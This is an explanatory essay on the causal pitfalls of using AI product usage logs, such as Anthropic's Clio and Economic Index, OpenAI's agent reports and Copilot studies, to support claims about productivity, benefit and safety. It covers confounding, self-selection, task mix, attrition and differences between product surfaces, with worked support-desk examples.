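# Using AI Usage Logs as Evidence of What AI Does: Causal Pitfalls and Better Study Designs

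## What usage logs record and what a causal claim requires

A usage log, which engineers also call "deployment telemetry", is the set of records that an AI product generates as people use it. It includes the text of conversations, the time of each message, clicks, and counts of tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. Companies need these records for billing and for finding faults, and they now also use them to support public claims about what AI does for people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has estimated from transcripts that Claude cuts the time a task takes by about 80%. Others use logs to argue that AI benefits its users or that a model is safe.

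Claims of this kind are causal. Someone who says that an AI tool saves time is comparing how long people took with how long the same people would have taken on the same tasks without the tool. The second time is an unobserved counterfactual: what would have happened to the same people or tasks without the AI, or with a different version of it. Usage logs contain no counterfactuals, so analysts substitute a comparison group, usually other people who did not use AI or the same people at an earlier date. Most problems with these claims come from that substitution.

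### From conversations to counts

Usage logs can contain both direct measurements, such as the time of a message or the number of tokens it consumed, and judgements made by a model that read the transcript afterwards. Both may end up as columns in the same table. In the January issue of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) assessed how complex tasks were and how often Claude succeeded by asking Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts. The June issue (Anthropic, 2026) added hourly sampling and a classifier that sorts each conversation's main output into one of more than 30 types. The classifier found such an output in 93% of conversations in the chat app and in Cowork, a tool for longer tasks. The most common types were explanations (17%) and documents or reports (15%).

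No team of humans could read millions of conversations, and users would have good reason to object to people reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to avoid both problems. (According to a note on the announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the tool has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026.) The analyst first writes a question, such as what task the user wants done, and Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample, leaving out private details. Anthropic calls each question a facet, and a program can compute simple ones, like the number of turns, without Claude. An embedding model then converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that places answers with similar meanings close together, and an algorithm called k-means divides the vectors into a preset number of clusters. Claude reads a sample from each cluster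 and writes a title and a summary. The system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude removes any whose summary still contains private information. A last stage groups the thousands of remaining clusters under broader headings, and the analyst sees titles and counts.

A worked example in the Clio paper uses a conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A user wanted a social media caption for a short video on why local small businesses should use video marketing. Claude's summary describes a request for a caption about the benefits of digital marketing, which loses the detail that the subject was video. Clio then grouped the conversation with other caption requests, placed that cluster under social media content, and placed that in turn under digital marketing strategy, where the conversation adds one to a count.

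Clio sorts conversations by topic accurately. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, and Clio put 94% in the right category. On a parallel set about harmful subjects, it put 84% in the right category. Reviewers who compared 200 real conversations with their summaries judged 96% of the summaries accurate. These figures don't apply to every question an analyst might ask. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns that the 2024 tests did not cover facets in which Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so Anthropic advises using fixed categories to measure how common something is. If a question requires an answer, Claude will give one even when the conversation offers little evidence. In a hypothetical example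 from Anthropic, an analyst asks for each user's attitude to running, and Claude infers from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sedentary activities.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, ran an automated classifier over a representative sample of ChatGPT's logs and found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. The sample held about 1.1 million conversations, according to a summary from Harvard, and no member of the team saw what users wrote. The United Nations University (UNU) adds that the researchers' secure environment returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. The study describes usage well, but its abstract also concludes that ChatGPT provides economic value through decision support. That is a claim about how people would have decided without ChatGPT, which shares of messages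 alone cannot establish.

### What the log leaves out

A product's usage log has no data on people who don't use the product. Researchers have to reach them another way, as Anthropic did in early 2026 when it surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists. The survey is the baseline for an experiment that gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A company's log can also miss people who use its model through other companies' platforms. PPC Land points out that the Economic Index draws on Claude.ai and Anthropic's own developer interface, which is separate from Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

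Even for users, the log covers little beyond the session. If a support agent reads a draft reply, calls the customer and then rewrites the draft in another program, the log records only the draft. Session counts are also a poor guide to how people divide their working time. In Anthropic's November 2026 study of research use, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, while researchers spent an estimated 27.6% of their time on it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Nor do hours of use show how much unaided work they replace. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people found average use of 20 hours a week. Those hours might replace 30 hours of unaided programming, or ten, or none if the user would never have started the project without the tool.

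Usage logs also don't record what happens after a conversation, such as whether the code still ran months later or whether the customer came back with the same complaint. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's fundamental limits, since the system analyses conversations and not the actions that follow. In June 2026, Anthropic tried to supply some of this missing information by linking survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of their sessions. Of the respondents, 86% reported gains in speed. This result is useful, but the survey reached only Claude users, the analysis dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions, and people who report working faster are estimating from memory how quickly they would have worked without Claude.

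### Two outcomes for every person

Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome if they use the AI, and Y(0) for the same person's outcome over the same period if they do not. The effect of the AI on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Since each person either uses the AI or does not, one of the two numbers is always missing. The chapter *Potential Outcomes Causal Model* in the textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape* calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and traces the notation to work by Splawa-Neyman in 1923 and Rubin in 1974. Current AI research uses the same notation. For example, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which examines when language models can stand in for human subjects in product experiments, defines Y(W) as the outcome under treatment W.

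Nobody can observe an individual effect, so researchers estimate averages and must specify which one they mean. The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure, defined by whose outcomes it covers, which two conditions it compares, and over what period. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone, users and non-users alike. The effect on users (in textbooks, the average treatment effect on the treated) is the mean over the people who chose the AI. The effect of access (the intention-to-treat effect) is the average effect of being offered the AI, whether or not people use it. Sant’Anna (2024), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, similarly asks separately how the offer of a job training course affects earnings and how the course itself does.

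### The support desk

An invented firm offers an AI assistant to all 1,000 of its support agents. Of these, 400 choose to use it and 600 do not. Users resolve 60 tickets a week on average, and non-users resolve 45. Because the firm is invented, the example can also include numbers that no real firm could observe.

| Group | Agents | Y(1): tickets with the assistant | Y(0): tickets without it | Gain |
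|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 | 60 (visible) | 54 (hidden) | 6 |
| Non-users | 600 | 47 (hidden) | 45 (visible) | 2 |
| All agents | 1,000 | 52.2 | 48.6 | 3.6 |

A manager who compares the visible averages finds users ahead by 15 tickets a week. The assistant's vendor couldn't make this comparison from the assistant's log alone, because the 45 comes from the firm's ticketing system.

The assistant accounts for 6 of the 15 tickets, because users would have resolved 54 without it. The other 9 are a baseline difference, the lead users would have had over non-users if the assistant had never existed. Perhaps experienced agents were quicker to try it and also clear more tickets. That is confounding, a difference in outcomes produced by a third factor that also influences who uses AI.

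So the gap of 15 tickets is 6 + 9, where 6 is the effect on users. The average effect over all 1,000 agents is smaller, because the 600 non-users would gain only 2 tickets each. Weighting the gains by group size gives 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6. The difference between 6 and 3.6 is 0.6 × (6 − 2) = 2.4, and it arises because the agents who stood to gain most signed up. The full split is 15 = 3.6 + 9 + 2.4.

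The same algebra works for any such comparison. Let D = 1 for users and D = 0 for non-users, let p be the share of people who use the AI, and let E[ ] denote an average. Then:

Observed gap = average effect + baseline difference + (1 − p) × (effect on users − effect on non-users)

Here the observed gap is E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0], the average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], and the baseline difference is E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]. Textbooks call the baseline difference "selection bias" and the term with (1 − p) "heterogeneous treatment effect bias". To derive the formula, we subtract and add E[Y(0) | D = 1] on the left, which splits the gap into the effect on users plus the baseline difference. The average effect is p times the effect on users plus (1 − p) times the effect on non-users, so the effect on users equals the average effect plus the term with (1 − p).

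Which number the firm needs depends on what it is deciding. If the question is whether to keep paying for the assistant, the effect on users is the right one: 400 agents gain 6 tickets each, or 2,400 tickets a week, where the raw gap would suggest 6,000. If the firm is thinking of making the assistant compulsory, it should care about the 600 holdouts, who would add 1,200 tickets a week between them and not 9,000. The effect of access, averaged over all 1,000 agents who received the offer, is 2,400 ÷ 1,000 = 2.4 tickets. (It equals the 2.4 in the split of the gap only by an accident of the numbers.)

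The bias can also make an AI look less helpful than it is. The *Mixtape* chapter describes a perfect doctor who gives each of ten patients whichever treatment, surgery or chemotherapy, will let that patient live longer. Surgery would add an average of 0.6 years across all ten, yet the surgical patients live 0.4 years less than the others, because the patients who benefit from surgery would have done very badly on chemotherapy (−0.4 = 0.6 − 4.8 + 3.8). Similarly, if the struggling agents at a support desk adopt an AI assistant first, they might still perform worse than the non-users even though the assistant helps them a great deal.

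### Why a bigger log does not help

Suppose weekly tickets vary within each group with a standard deviation of 10. With 400 users and 600 non-users, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 13.7 to 16.3. With a hundred times as many agents, it runs from about 14.9 to 15.1. The extra data makes the estimate of 15 more precise but doesn't move it towards 3.6, because the added users have the same head start and the same reasons for signing up. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the baseline difference or the difference in gains.

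Survey statisticians know that a large sample can mislead if it isn't random. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (2018), Meng calculated that self-reported voting preferences from about 2.3 million Americans, 1% of eligible voters, could estimate support for Donald Trump no more accurately than a random sample of about 400, because of a tiny correlation between how people vote and whether they report it. In the abstract of a 2018 talk at McGill, Meng warned that more data can make us more confident in a wrong answer, because the bias of a nonrandom sample, relative to the standard error of a random one, grows with the square root of the population.

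Meng wrote about polling, but the same problem occurs twice at the support desk, where the users are a self-selected sample of Y(1) and the non-users are a self-selected sample of Y(0). The users' average of 60 tickets is 7.8 above the true average of Y(1), which is 52.2. The non-users' average of 45 is 3.6 below the true average of Y(0), which is 48.6. Together, these errors make the gap between the groups overstate the effect by 11.4 tickets.

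Data from random assignment would help. If the firm chose 400 agents at random and all of them used the assistant, while the other 600 did not, the two groups would on average have the same Y(1) and the same Y(0), so the baseline difference and the difference in gains would both be zero in expectation. The gap would be close to 52.2 − 48.6 = 3.6, and a larger sample would tend to bring it closer.

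Even a lottery rests on assumptions that are easy to overlook when working from logs. One is that one agent's use of the assistant does not affect other agents' outcomes. Support agents often share a queue, and if assistant users quickly clear the easy tickets, their colleagues are left with the hard ones and fall below the 45 they would otherwise have managed. This effect, called interference, inflates the gap between the two groups. Another assumption is that "using the assistant" means the same thing for everyone, which is doubtful when the vendor can replace the underlying model overnight. The product also reacts to its users. *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry* (2026) lists "policy feedback" among the reasons why logged behaviour misleads, alongside confounding and selective exposure.

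### Stating a claim in five parts

A causal claim can be checked once it specifies a population, an AI condition, a comparison condition, an outcome and a period. For the support desk, the claim is that among the 400 agents who chose the assistant (population), using it (AI condition) rather than working without any AI (comparison condition) raised tickets resolved per week (outcome) by 6 during the first quarter (period). If any part is missing, the number could mean several things.

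Published claims are rarely stated in this form. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. The June Economic Index reports that 68% of surveyed Claude users say they learn more with AI. In a third example, which is invented but of a familiar kind, a developer calls its new model safer because automated classifiers flagged fewer conversations after the release. The table restates all three claims this way. Where a claim leaves something unspecified, the table fills it in with one of several reasonable choices.

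| | Productivity | Benefit | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools | People learn more with AI | The new model is safer |
| Population | Anthropic employees who adopted the tools | Claude users with at least five sessions in the survey window | Everyone who used the chat app in the month before release |
| AI condition | Work with the new tools | Claude as it stood in spring 2026 | The new model answers |
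| Comparison condition | The same employees in the same months, with their earlier tools | The same people with no AI model | The previous model answers the same people in the same month |
| Outcome | Code, sales or contracts per person | Score on a test of job skills | Share of conversations with harmful help, as human reviewers judge it |
| Period | Six months from adoption | One year | One month from release |

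Wilmers and colleagues follow the same employee over time, which is better than comparing users with non-users because an employee's lasting traits cancel out. But as the table shows, the causal claim requires a comparison with the same months under the earlier tools. A before-and-after comparison uses earlier months instead, when the employee also had less experience and perhaps different projects.

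The learning claim differs much more from its restated form. The respondents assessed themselves, and Anthropic acknowledges that their answers do not rule out skill erosion.

The safety claim uses flags as a measure of harm. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers flagged 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. If users shift towards requests that the classifiers miss, flags fall even though harm does not. The Clio paper adds that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

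### No AI, or the previous model

Headlines probably omit the comparison condition more often than any of the other four parts. Suppose the support desk's assistant recently moved to a new model, and that its 400 users would have resolved 58 tickets a week with the old one. The assistant adds 6 tickets compared with no AI and 2 compared with the previous model. Both figures are correct, but a firm deciding whether to cancel its contract needs the first, while a firm deciding whether to pay extra for the upgrade needs the second.

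Real studies mix the two comparisons. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has been studying Claude Code sessions from before and after a model release. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that METR compares Claude's guess of how long each task would have taken without AI with the time the task took with different Claude models. The early result is that newer models give a significant speedup over older ones. This result compares models, but it relies on an estimate of how long the tasks would have taken without AI, and the log contains no sessions without AI.

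Comparing a model with its predecessor is also difficult, even though logs cover both, because users and products decide which model gets which request. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a router, a component that sends each query to one of several models to balance quality against cost. If the router sends hard queries to the strongest model, that model's average results may look mediocre, and comparing averages across models does not identify the effect of sending a given query to one model rather than another. A similar problem arises without a router. In the June Economic Index, Opus models, among Anthropic's most capable, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, so comparing Opus with the other models largely means comparing programming with chat.

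A new chatbot model can improve safety compared with the old model but reduce it compared with no chatbot. Suppose 10,000 people have a question about a medicine, and 30 of them would take a wrong dose if they all used a search engine, 50 if they used a chatbot's old model, and 40 if they used its new model. The new model would lead to 10 fewer wrong doses than the old one but 10 more than the search engine.

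A causal claim also needs to define "no AI." A support agent who loses the firm's assistant may go back to the manual or open a rival chatbot on a phone. If most agents would switch to another chatbot, removing the assistant has little effect on the firm, even though AI as a whole makes a large difference to the agents' work.

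## Self-selection: who uses AI, for which tasks, and who keeps using it

A conversation appears in a usage log only if someone adopted the AI, chose a task for it, and was still using it that day. Agents at the support desk make these choices themselves, for reasons that also affect how well they work. This self-selection causes several biases. Adoption mostly biases comparisons between users and non-users, task choice biases success rates, and quitting biases comparisons between long-time and new users. An analyst who corrects for one of these biases can still be badly wrong because of another.

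### Who adopts

People tend to take up a tool when they expect to gain from it and when it is easy to try. Both are more likely for people who are already good at the work or comfortable with software, so comparing users with non-users usually makes AI look more useful than it is, as with the 9-ticket head start at the support desk.

Claude's users differ from the workforce as a whole. In the Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic linked to usage records, people in computing and mathematical jobs made up about 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of US employment. Women made up 12% of respondents. Some of this skew may reflect who answers surveys, but computing accounts for a similar share of Claude usage.

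Early adopters aren't always the stronger users, though. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, between April and September 2024. Those who joined later wrote more complex messages and brought more complex tasks than those who joined earlier. Comparing long-time users with new ones on such a product would understate the value of experience.

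The most useful check is to compare users' and non-users' outcomes before adoption. The support firm has ticket records from the quarter before the assistant arrived. If the eventual users were already 9 tickets a week ahead, the analyst can subtract that lead from the later gap. The check can't show how much the non-users would gain from the assistant, and it fails if something else changed for users when they signed up, such as a move to an easier queue.

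### Skill and optimism among users

Selection also complicates comparisons between users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale, considering how precisely the user framed instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the reverse. The rating applies to the task, not the person's career, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

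A classifier also judged whether each session achieved what the user wanted. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. Verified successes made up 15% of novice sessions and 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separate users in software jobs from everyone else, so differences in the broad type of task don't explain the gap.

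But both ratings come from the same transcript. When a session goes badly, Claude is likely to correct the user more often, and the classifier treats that as a sign of inexperience. Failure could therefore lower the expertise rating, which would explain some of the association. A measure of expertise from outside the session, such as years in the job or a test taken beforehand, would remove this problem.

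The study also has no counterfactual. Anthropic concludes that someone without expertise will get far less from the tool, but that depends on how each group would have done without it. Suppose novices would complete 2% of their tasks to the same standard unaided, and experts 25%. If the success rates with Claude are 15% and 33%, Claude adds 13 points for novices and 8 for experts, even though experts succeed more than twice as often. The unaided rates here are invented, and different ones would reverse the ranking. What the study does show is that knowledge of the problem predicts success with Claude Code better than a software job does. (People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and everyone else in about 26%.)

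Among sessions in the study that ran into trouble, 4% of novice sessions and 15% of expert sessions still ended in verified success. This gap may understate the value of expertise. Anthropic points out that experts get into trouble less often, and that their troubled sessions involve work worth roughly twice as much, which suggests harder problems. However, the controls for task value already remove part of the difference in difficulty.

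A different problem with the survey is that the direction of cause is unclear. For each respondent, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions and measured the share in which the person handed over a task with little further input. Respondents with the highest shares were the most optimistic about how AI would affect them over the next year in pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, autonomy, human contact and sense of meaning.

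Delegation may produce benefits that make people optimistic, or optimists may be readier to delegate. Some people may also have delegated heavily, got poor results and quit after too few sessions to be in the sample. Anthropic says it cannot rule out selection by enthusiasm, but notes that the result barely changes after controlling for how long a person has used Claude, which it treats as a proxy for enthusiasm. That proxy is weak, since someone may have adopted Claude early simply because they are a programmer.

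Surveying the same people repeatedly would better show whether optimism comes before or after heavier delegation. In this survey, delegation and optimism were correlated among the regular Claude users who answered. Their answers are forecasts, so they don't show that delegating improves anyone's career.

### Which tasks people hand over

People give AI the tasks they expect it to handle and keep the rest. A success rate from a log covers only the tasks they handed over, so it will usually be higher than the rate the AI would achieve across all their work. The logged rate also shifts whenever people change which tasks they delegate.

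This matters for a widely reported figure about coding agents inside OpenAI, from the November edition of the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

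A change in the tasks could produce a rise like this even if the assistant's ability stayed the same. Suppose the support desk's assistant can resolve 70% of password resets and 10% of billing disputes unaided in both March and October. Between those months, agents learn what it is good at.

| | Handed over in March | Resolved | Handed over in October | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password resets | 100 | 70 | 300 | 210 |
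| Billing disputes | 400 | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| All tickets | 500 | 110 (22%) | 500 | 230 (46%) |

The success rate more than doubles, although the assistant is no better at either kind of ticket.

The bias reverses when people start to trust an AI with harder work. Suppose that by December the assistant resolves 80% of resets and 20% of disputes, but agents now hand over 50 resets and 450 disputes. It resolves 40 + 90 = 130 of the 500 tickets, so its success rate falls from 46% to 26% even though it has improved at both. Real users do raise their demands. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that, among individual users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the share who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of 2026.

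An analyst can check for both problems by holding the mix of tasks fixed. With March's mix of 20% resets and 80% disputes, the assistant's success rate is 22% in March, 22% in October and 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32% in December. These rates show the true pattern as long as tickets within each category stay equally hard.

OpenAI partly accounted for changes in the mix of tasks by grouping them by estimated human time. This prevents a general move towards longer tasks from lowering the success rate, but two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI also reported success by type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Because these rates cover a single period, they don't show how much agents improved at each type. EconoTimes reports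 that OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also lists stronger models and better delegation as possible explanations.

If the rates for the two task types had stayed constant since March, moving one task in a hundred from serving code to monitoring would have raised the overall rate by 0.54 points. A 23-point rise would have required moving about 43 tasks in every hundred. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs, but a shift that large in seven months seems unlikely. Better agents therefore probably explain part of the rise. It is hard to say how much, because researchers may also have learned which monitoring or coding jobs an agent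 can finish.

People also choose whether to intervene in an agent's work. In the September report, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher who supervises one agent may correct a mistake that the agent would have fixed itself, while a researcher with four agents running may not notice the mistake. The rate of unaided success could therefore rise because researchers are busier, even if the agents have not improved.

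A stronger test would give the March and October agents the same set of tasks, drawn at random from everything researchers had to do. Even experiments need to guard against task choice, since developers in METR's trials withheld some of their tasks. Another option is to measure the share of all work that AI does. The Rundown AI cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Delegating only easy tasks would raise a success rate but would do little to raise this share. A weakness of Anthropic's estimate is that it relies partly on Claude's ratings.

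### Who keeps using it

People who get little from a tool tend to stop using it, so long-standing users usually benefit more from it than the average person who signed up. Suppose 100 support agents start using an AI assistant in January. Half of them succeed in 80% of their sessions and half in 50%, and nobody improves. By July, 10 of the stronger users and 30 of the weaker ones have quit. The remaining 60 average 70%, while a new group with January's original mix averages 65%. Experience appears to raise the success rate by 5 percentage points, but the difference comes entirely from more of the weaker users quitting.

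Anthropic found a gap of the same size in its March 2026 Economic Index, which used conversations from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. They also used Claude more for work and brought tasks that required more education, so Anthropic compared them with newer users within narrowly defined tasks, such as valuing a particular company. The gap shrank to about 3 points, then was about 4 after further controls for model, type of use and country.

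These controls make it unlikely that long-standing users succeed more often just because they bring different kinds of tasks. But the controls can't account for people who quit, because those people aren't in the data. Anthropic acknowledges this and says the gap in success could reflect learning, differences between early and late adopters, or the departure of people whose tasks suited Claude less well. Controlling for the task and the model could also hide some learning, if people learn which tasks to bring and which model to choose.

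Each explanation predicts a different pattern in records that follow people from their first day. If users learn, the same person's success rate should rise over time. If better users joined earlier, early cohorts should have done better in their first month than later cohorts did in theirs. If unsuccessful users leave, those who later quit should have had worse first months than those in the same cohort who stayed. In the invented example, the January agents who stayed averaged 70% from the beginning, and those who quit averaged 57.5%. All three explanations can be partly true, and these comparisons would help show how much each contributes.

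Following the same people over six months also mixes the effects of their growing experience with those of model upgrades. A one-week snapshot largely avoids this problem, but it can't separate experience from sign-up date. The best period for measuring learning is one in which the product stayed the same.

The most successful users sometimes leave a product. Since August 2025, the share of Claude.ai conversations about computing and mathematical tasks has fallen by 18%, and Anthropic attributes part of the change in usage to coding work moving to Claude Code. If skilled programmers leave the chat app for a better tool, the long-standing users who remain will look less skilled than the group that signed up, and the log will understate learning. Analysts should therefore check whether a user has moved to another of the company's products before counting the account as lost.

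*Adopt ≠ Adapt* comes closest to the analysis needed for the Claude data. Hicke and Tomlinson kept only people with no Copilot conversations in the previous three months, so that most would be new, and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last. Task completion rose by only 0–2%, and the complexity of messages by 6–10%. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes and were present from the start. Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did, and grouping people by start date showed that newcomers with different habits accounted for the trend.

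This makes learning a less likely explanation for most of the gap among Claude users, but it doesn't settle the question. Copilot users in 2024 mostly looked up simple facts, which takes less learning than long projects do. The study also covered at most six months of each person's use, while Anthropic's long-standing group had used Claude for at least six months. The study's completion label was weak, too. Two human annotators agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked, and Hicke and Tomlinson treat the label as a sign of how concrete a request was. Making the same comparison of first and later months for Claude accounts, including those that became inactive, would provide much better evidence.

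## Differences between product surfaces, excluded conversations and changing user bases

When programmers move their work from Claude's chat app to Claude Code, the records of both products change, even if the programmers and the model stay the same. People reach a model through different product surfaces, such as a chat app, a coding tool, an enterprise plan or a developer interface (API), and most published figures come from one or two of them. Each surface attracts different people and tasks, and may store a different kind of record. Companies also remove some conversations before they analyse the rest. A figure can therefore be accurate for one surface but misleading about the model, the company's other users or the workforce.

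### The same outputs in chat and in a coding tool

For its June Economic Index, Anthropic had a classifier rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of the 31 types of output, and the gap was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets.

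About two thirds of the average gap, or 0.25 points, comes from people delegating more in Claude Code on the same tasks. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Whether an analyst concludes that people write blog posts with Claude step by step or hand over the whole job would therefore depend on whether they have only the chat data or only the Claude Code data. The remaining third of the gap comes from differences in what people make on each surface. An app or website leaves more choices to Claude than a translation does, so a surface where people build more apps will score higher even if people delegate each kind of task in the same way.

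Model choice could also contribute, since Claude Code sessions run on Opus models far more often. When Anthropic compared only Sonnet conversations, a gap of 0.26 points remained, and it concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. Subtracting 0.26 from 0.37 does not give the model's contribution, because the Sonnet sessions are a different set with their own mix of outputs.

The gap also doesn't show that moving a chat user to Claude Code would make that person delegate more. Someone who opens a coding tool to write a blog post may already be used to specifying a whole job in one prompt. In Anthropic's linked survey, Claude Code's share of women's sessions was 6.3 percentage points lower than its share of men's after controlling for occupation, and women also used Claude in a less automated way. Comparing the same person's sessions on both surfaces, for the same type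 of output, would control for lasting differences between people, but not for how each person chooses a surface for each job.

### Half of tasks succeed at 3.5 hours, or at 19

METR measures a model's "task horizon", the longest task, in human working time, that the model completes at least half the time. In its January report, Anthropic calculated a similar measure from a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records, all from one week in November 2025. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly that Anthropic had to extrapolate the line to about 19 hours before it reached 50%.

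Nothing links an API request to earlier ones, so each API record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. A Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, in which the user can correct mistakes. The fivefold difference therefore doesn't mean that Claude is five times as capable in a chat window.

The way a log groups attempts can change the measured success rate even when the assistant and the work are the same. Suppose agents at the support desk bring 80 tickets to an assistant that has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, and they try each ticket up to three times. The assistant resolves 40 tickets on the first attempt, 20 on the second and 10 on the third. If the log stores all attempts on a ticket as one conversation, the success rate is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. If it stores each attempt separately, it holds 80 + 40 + 20 = 140 records with 70 successes,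 or 50%.

The tasks on the two surfaces differ as well. Anthropic classified 74% of API records as work, against 46% of Claude.ai conversations, and estimated that the average task would take a person 1.7 hours on the API and 3.1 hours on Claude.ai. API customers pick tasks that they can automate, while chat users pick tasks that benefit from iteration. (A single prompt from the middle of an exchange also gives Claude less to go on when it estimates times and judges success.)

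METR instead assigns every model the same tasks. Anthropic cites METR's time horizons of 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, but warns that a better model might not improve the results from Anthropic's logs, because users may bring harder versions of the same tasks. To measure what conversation adds, a researcher could give one model a fixed set of tasks twice, first allowing only a single response and then letting a person follow up.

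### Whose work appears in the log

Economists have begun to use conversation logs to score how exposed each occupation is to AI, and then to test whether employment has fallen in the most exposed ones. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows that such scores partly measure whose work appears on the platform. The paper divides each occupation's share of the platform's conversations by its share of employment to get a representation ratio, ψ. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 3.4% of US employment, so their ψ is about 9.4. Their share of conversations on Anthropic's API is 52%, so their ψ there is about 15. Food preparation workers account for 0.7% of consumer conversations and 8.8% of employment, so their ψ is about 0.08.

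The exposure score that a researcher calculates for occupation o from platform p is then:

E(o,p) = ψ(o,p) × E(o) + η(o,p) + u(o,p)

Here E(o) is true exposure, the share of the occupation's work in which AI could replace or complement a worker. The term η is the error from people bringing only some of their tasks to the platform, and u is random noise. If two occupations have a true exposure of 0.4 but ψ values of 2 and 0.5, their scores before the other errors are 0.8 and 0.2.

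Ordinary random noise in a score pulls an estimated effect towards zero. The error from ψ behaves differently because it is correlated with true exposure: the occupations whose tasks suit AI best also tend to be the ones with the most conversations. In a very large sample, the estimated effect approaches

β × λκ ÷ (λ²κ + 1)

where β is the true effect, λ is how much the platform's score rises on average when true exposure rises by one unit, and κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the rest of the score. With λ = 1 and κ = 4, the estimate is 80% of the true effect. With λ = 2 and the same κ, it is 47%. More conversations from the same platform leave λ where it is.

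To see how much this matters, Yin and Ogut used 13.1 million person-year observations from a US household survey covering 2015 to 2024. They compared how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations, varying only the exposure score. They put all the scores on a common scale to remove any uniform stretch, so the estimates differ only because the sources place occupations differently relative to one another. Before any correction for ψ, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of between 0.12 and 0.22 percentage points.

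Both extremes came from Claude's consumer app. The estimated fall was 0.12 points using conversations from December 2024 and 0.22 using conversations from February 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic launched Claude Code and changed its prices, and 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Whether the estimate grows or shrinks across releases depends on how the score is built. When Yin and Ogut used the same releases in a composite score, which combines conversation shares with ratings of how well AI suits each task, the estimated fall shrank from 0.11 points to 0.08.

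Using the composite score, Yin and Ogut estimated a fall in employment of 0.08 to 0.10 points from consumer conversations, but a rise of 0.02 to 0.06 points from API records in the same releases. They attribute the reversal to differences in the user base, since both channels share a vendor, a model family and a classifier.

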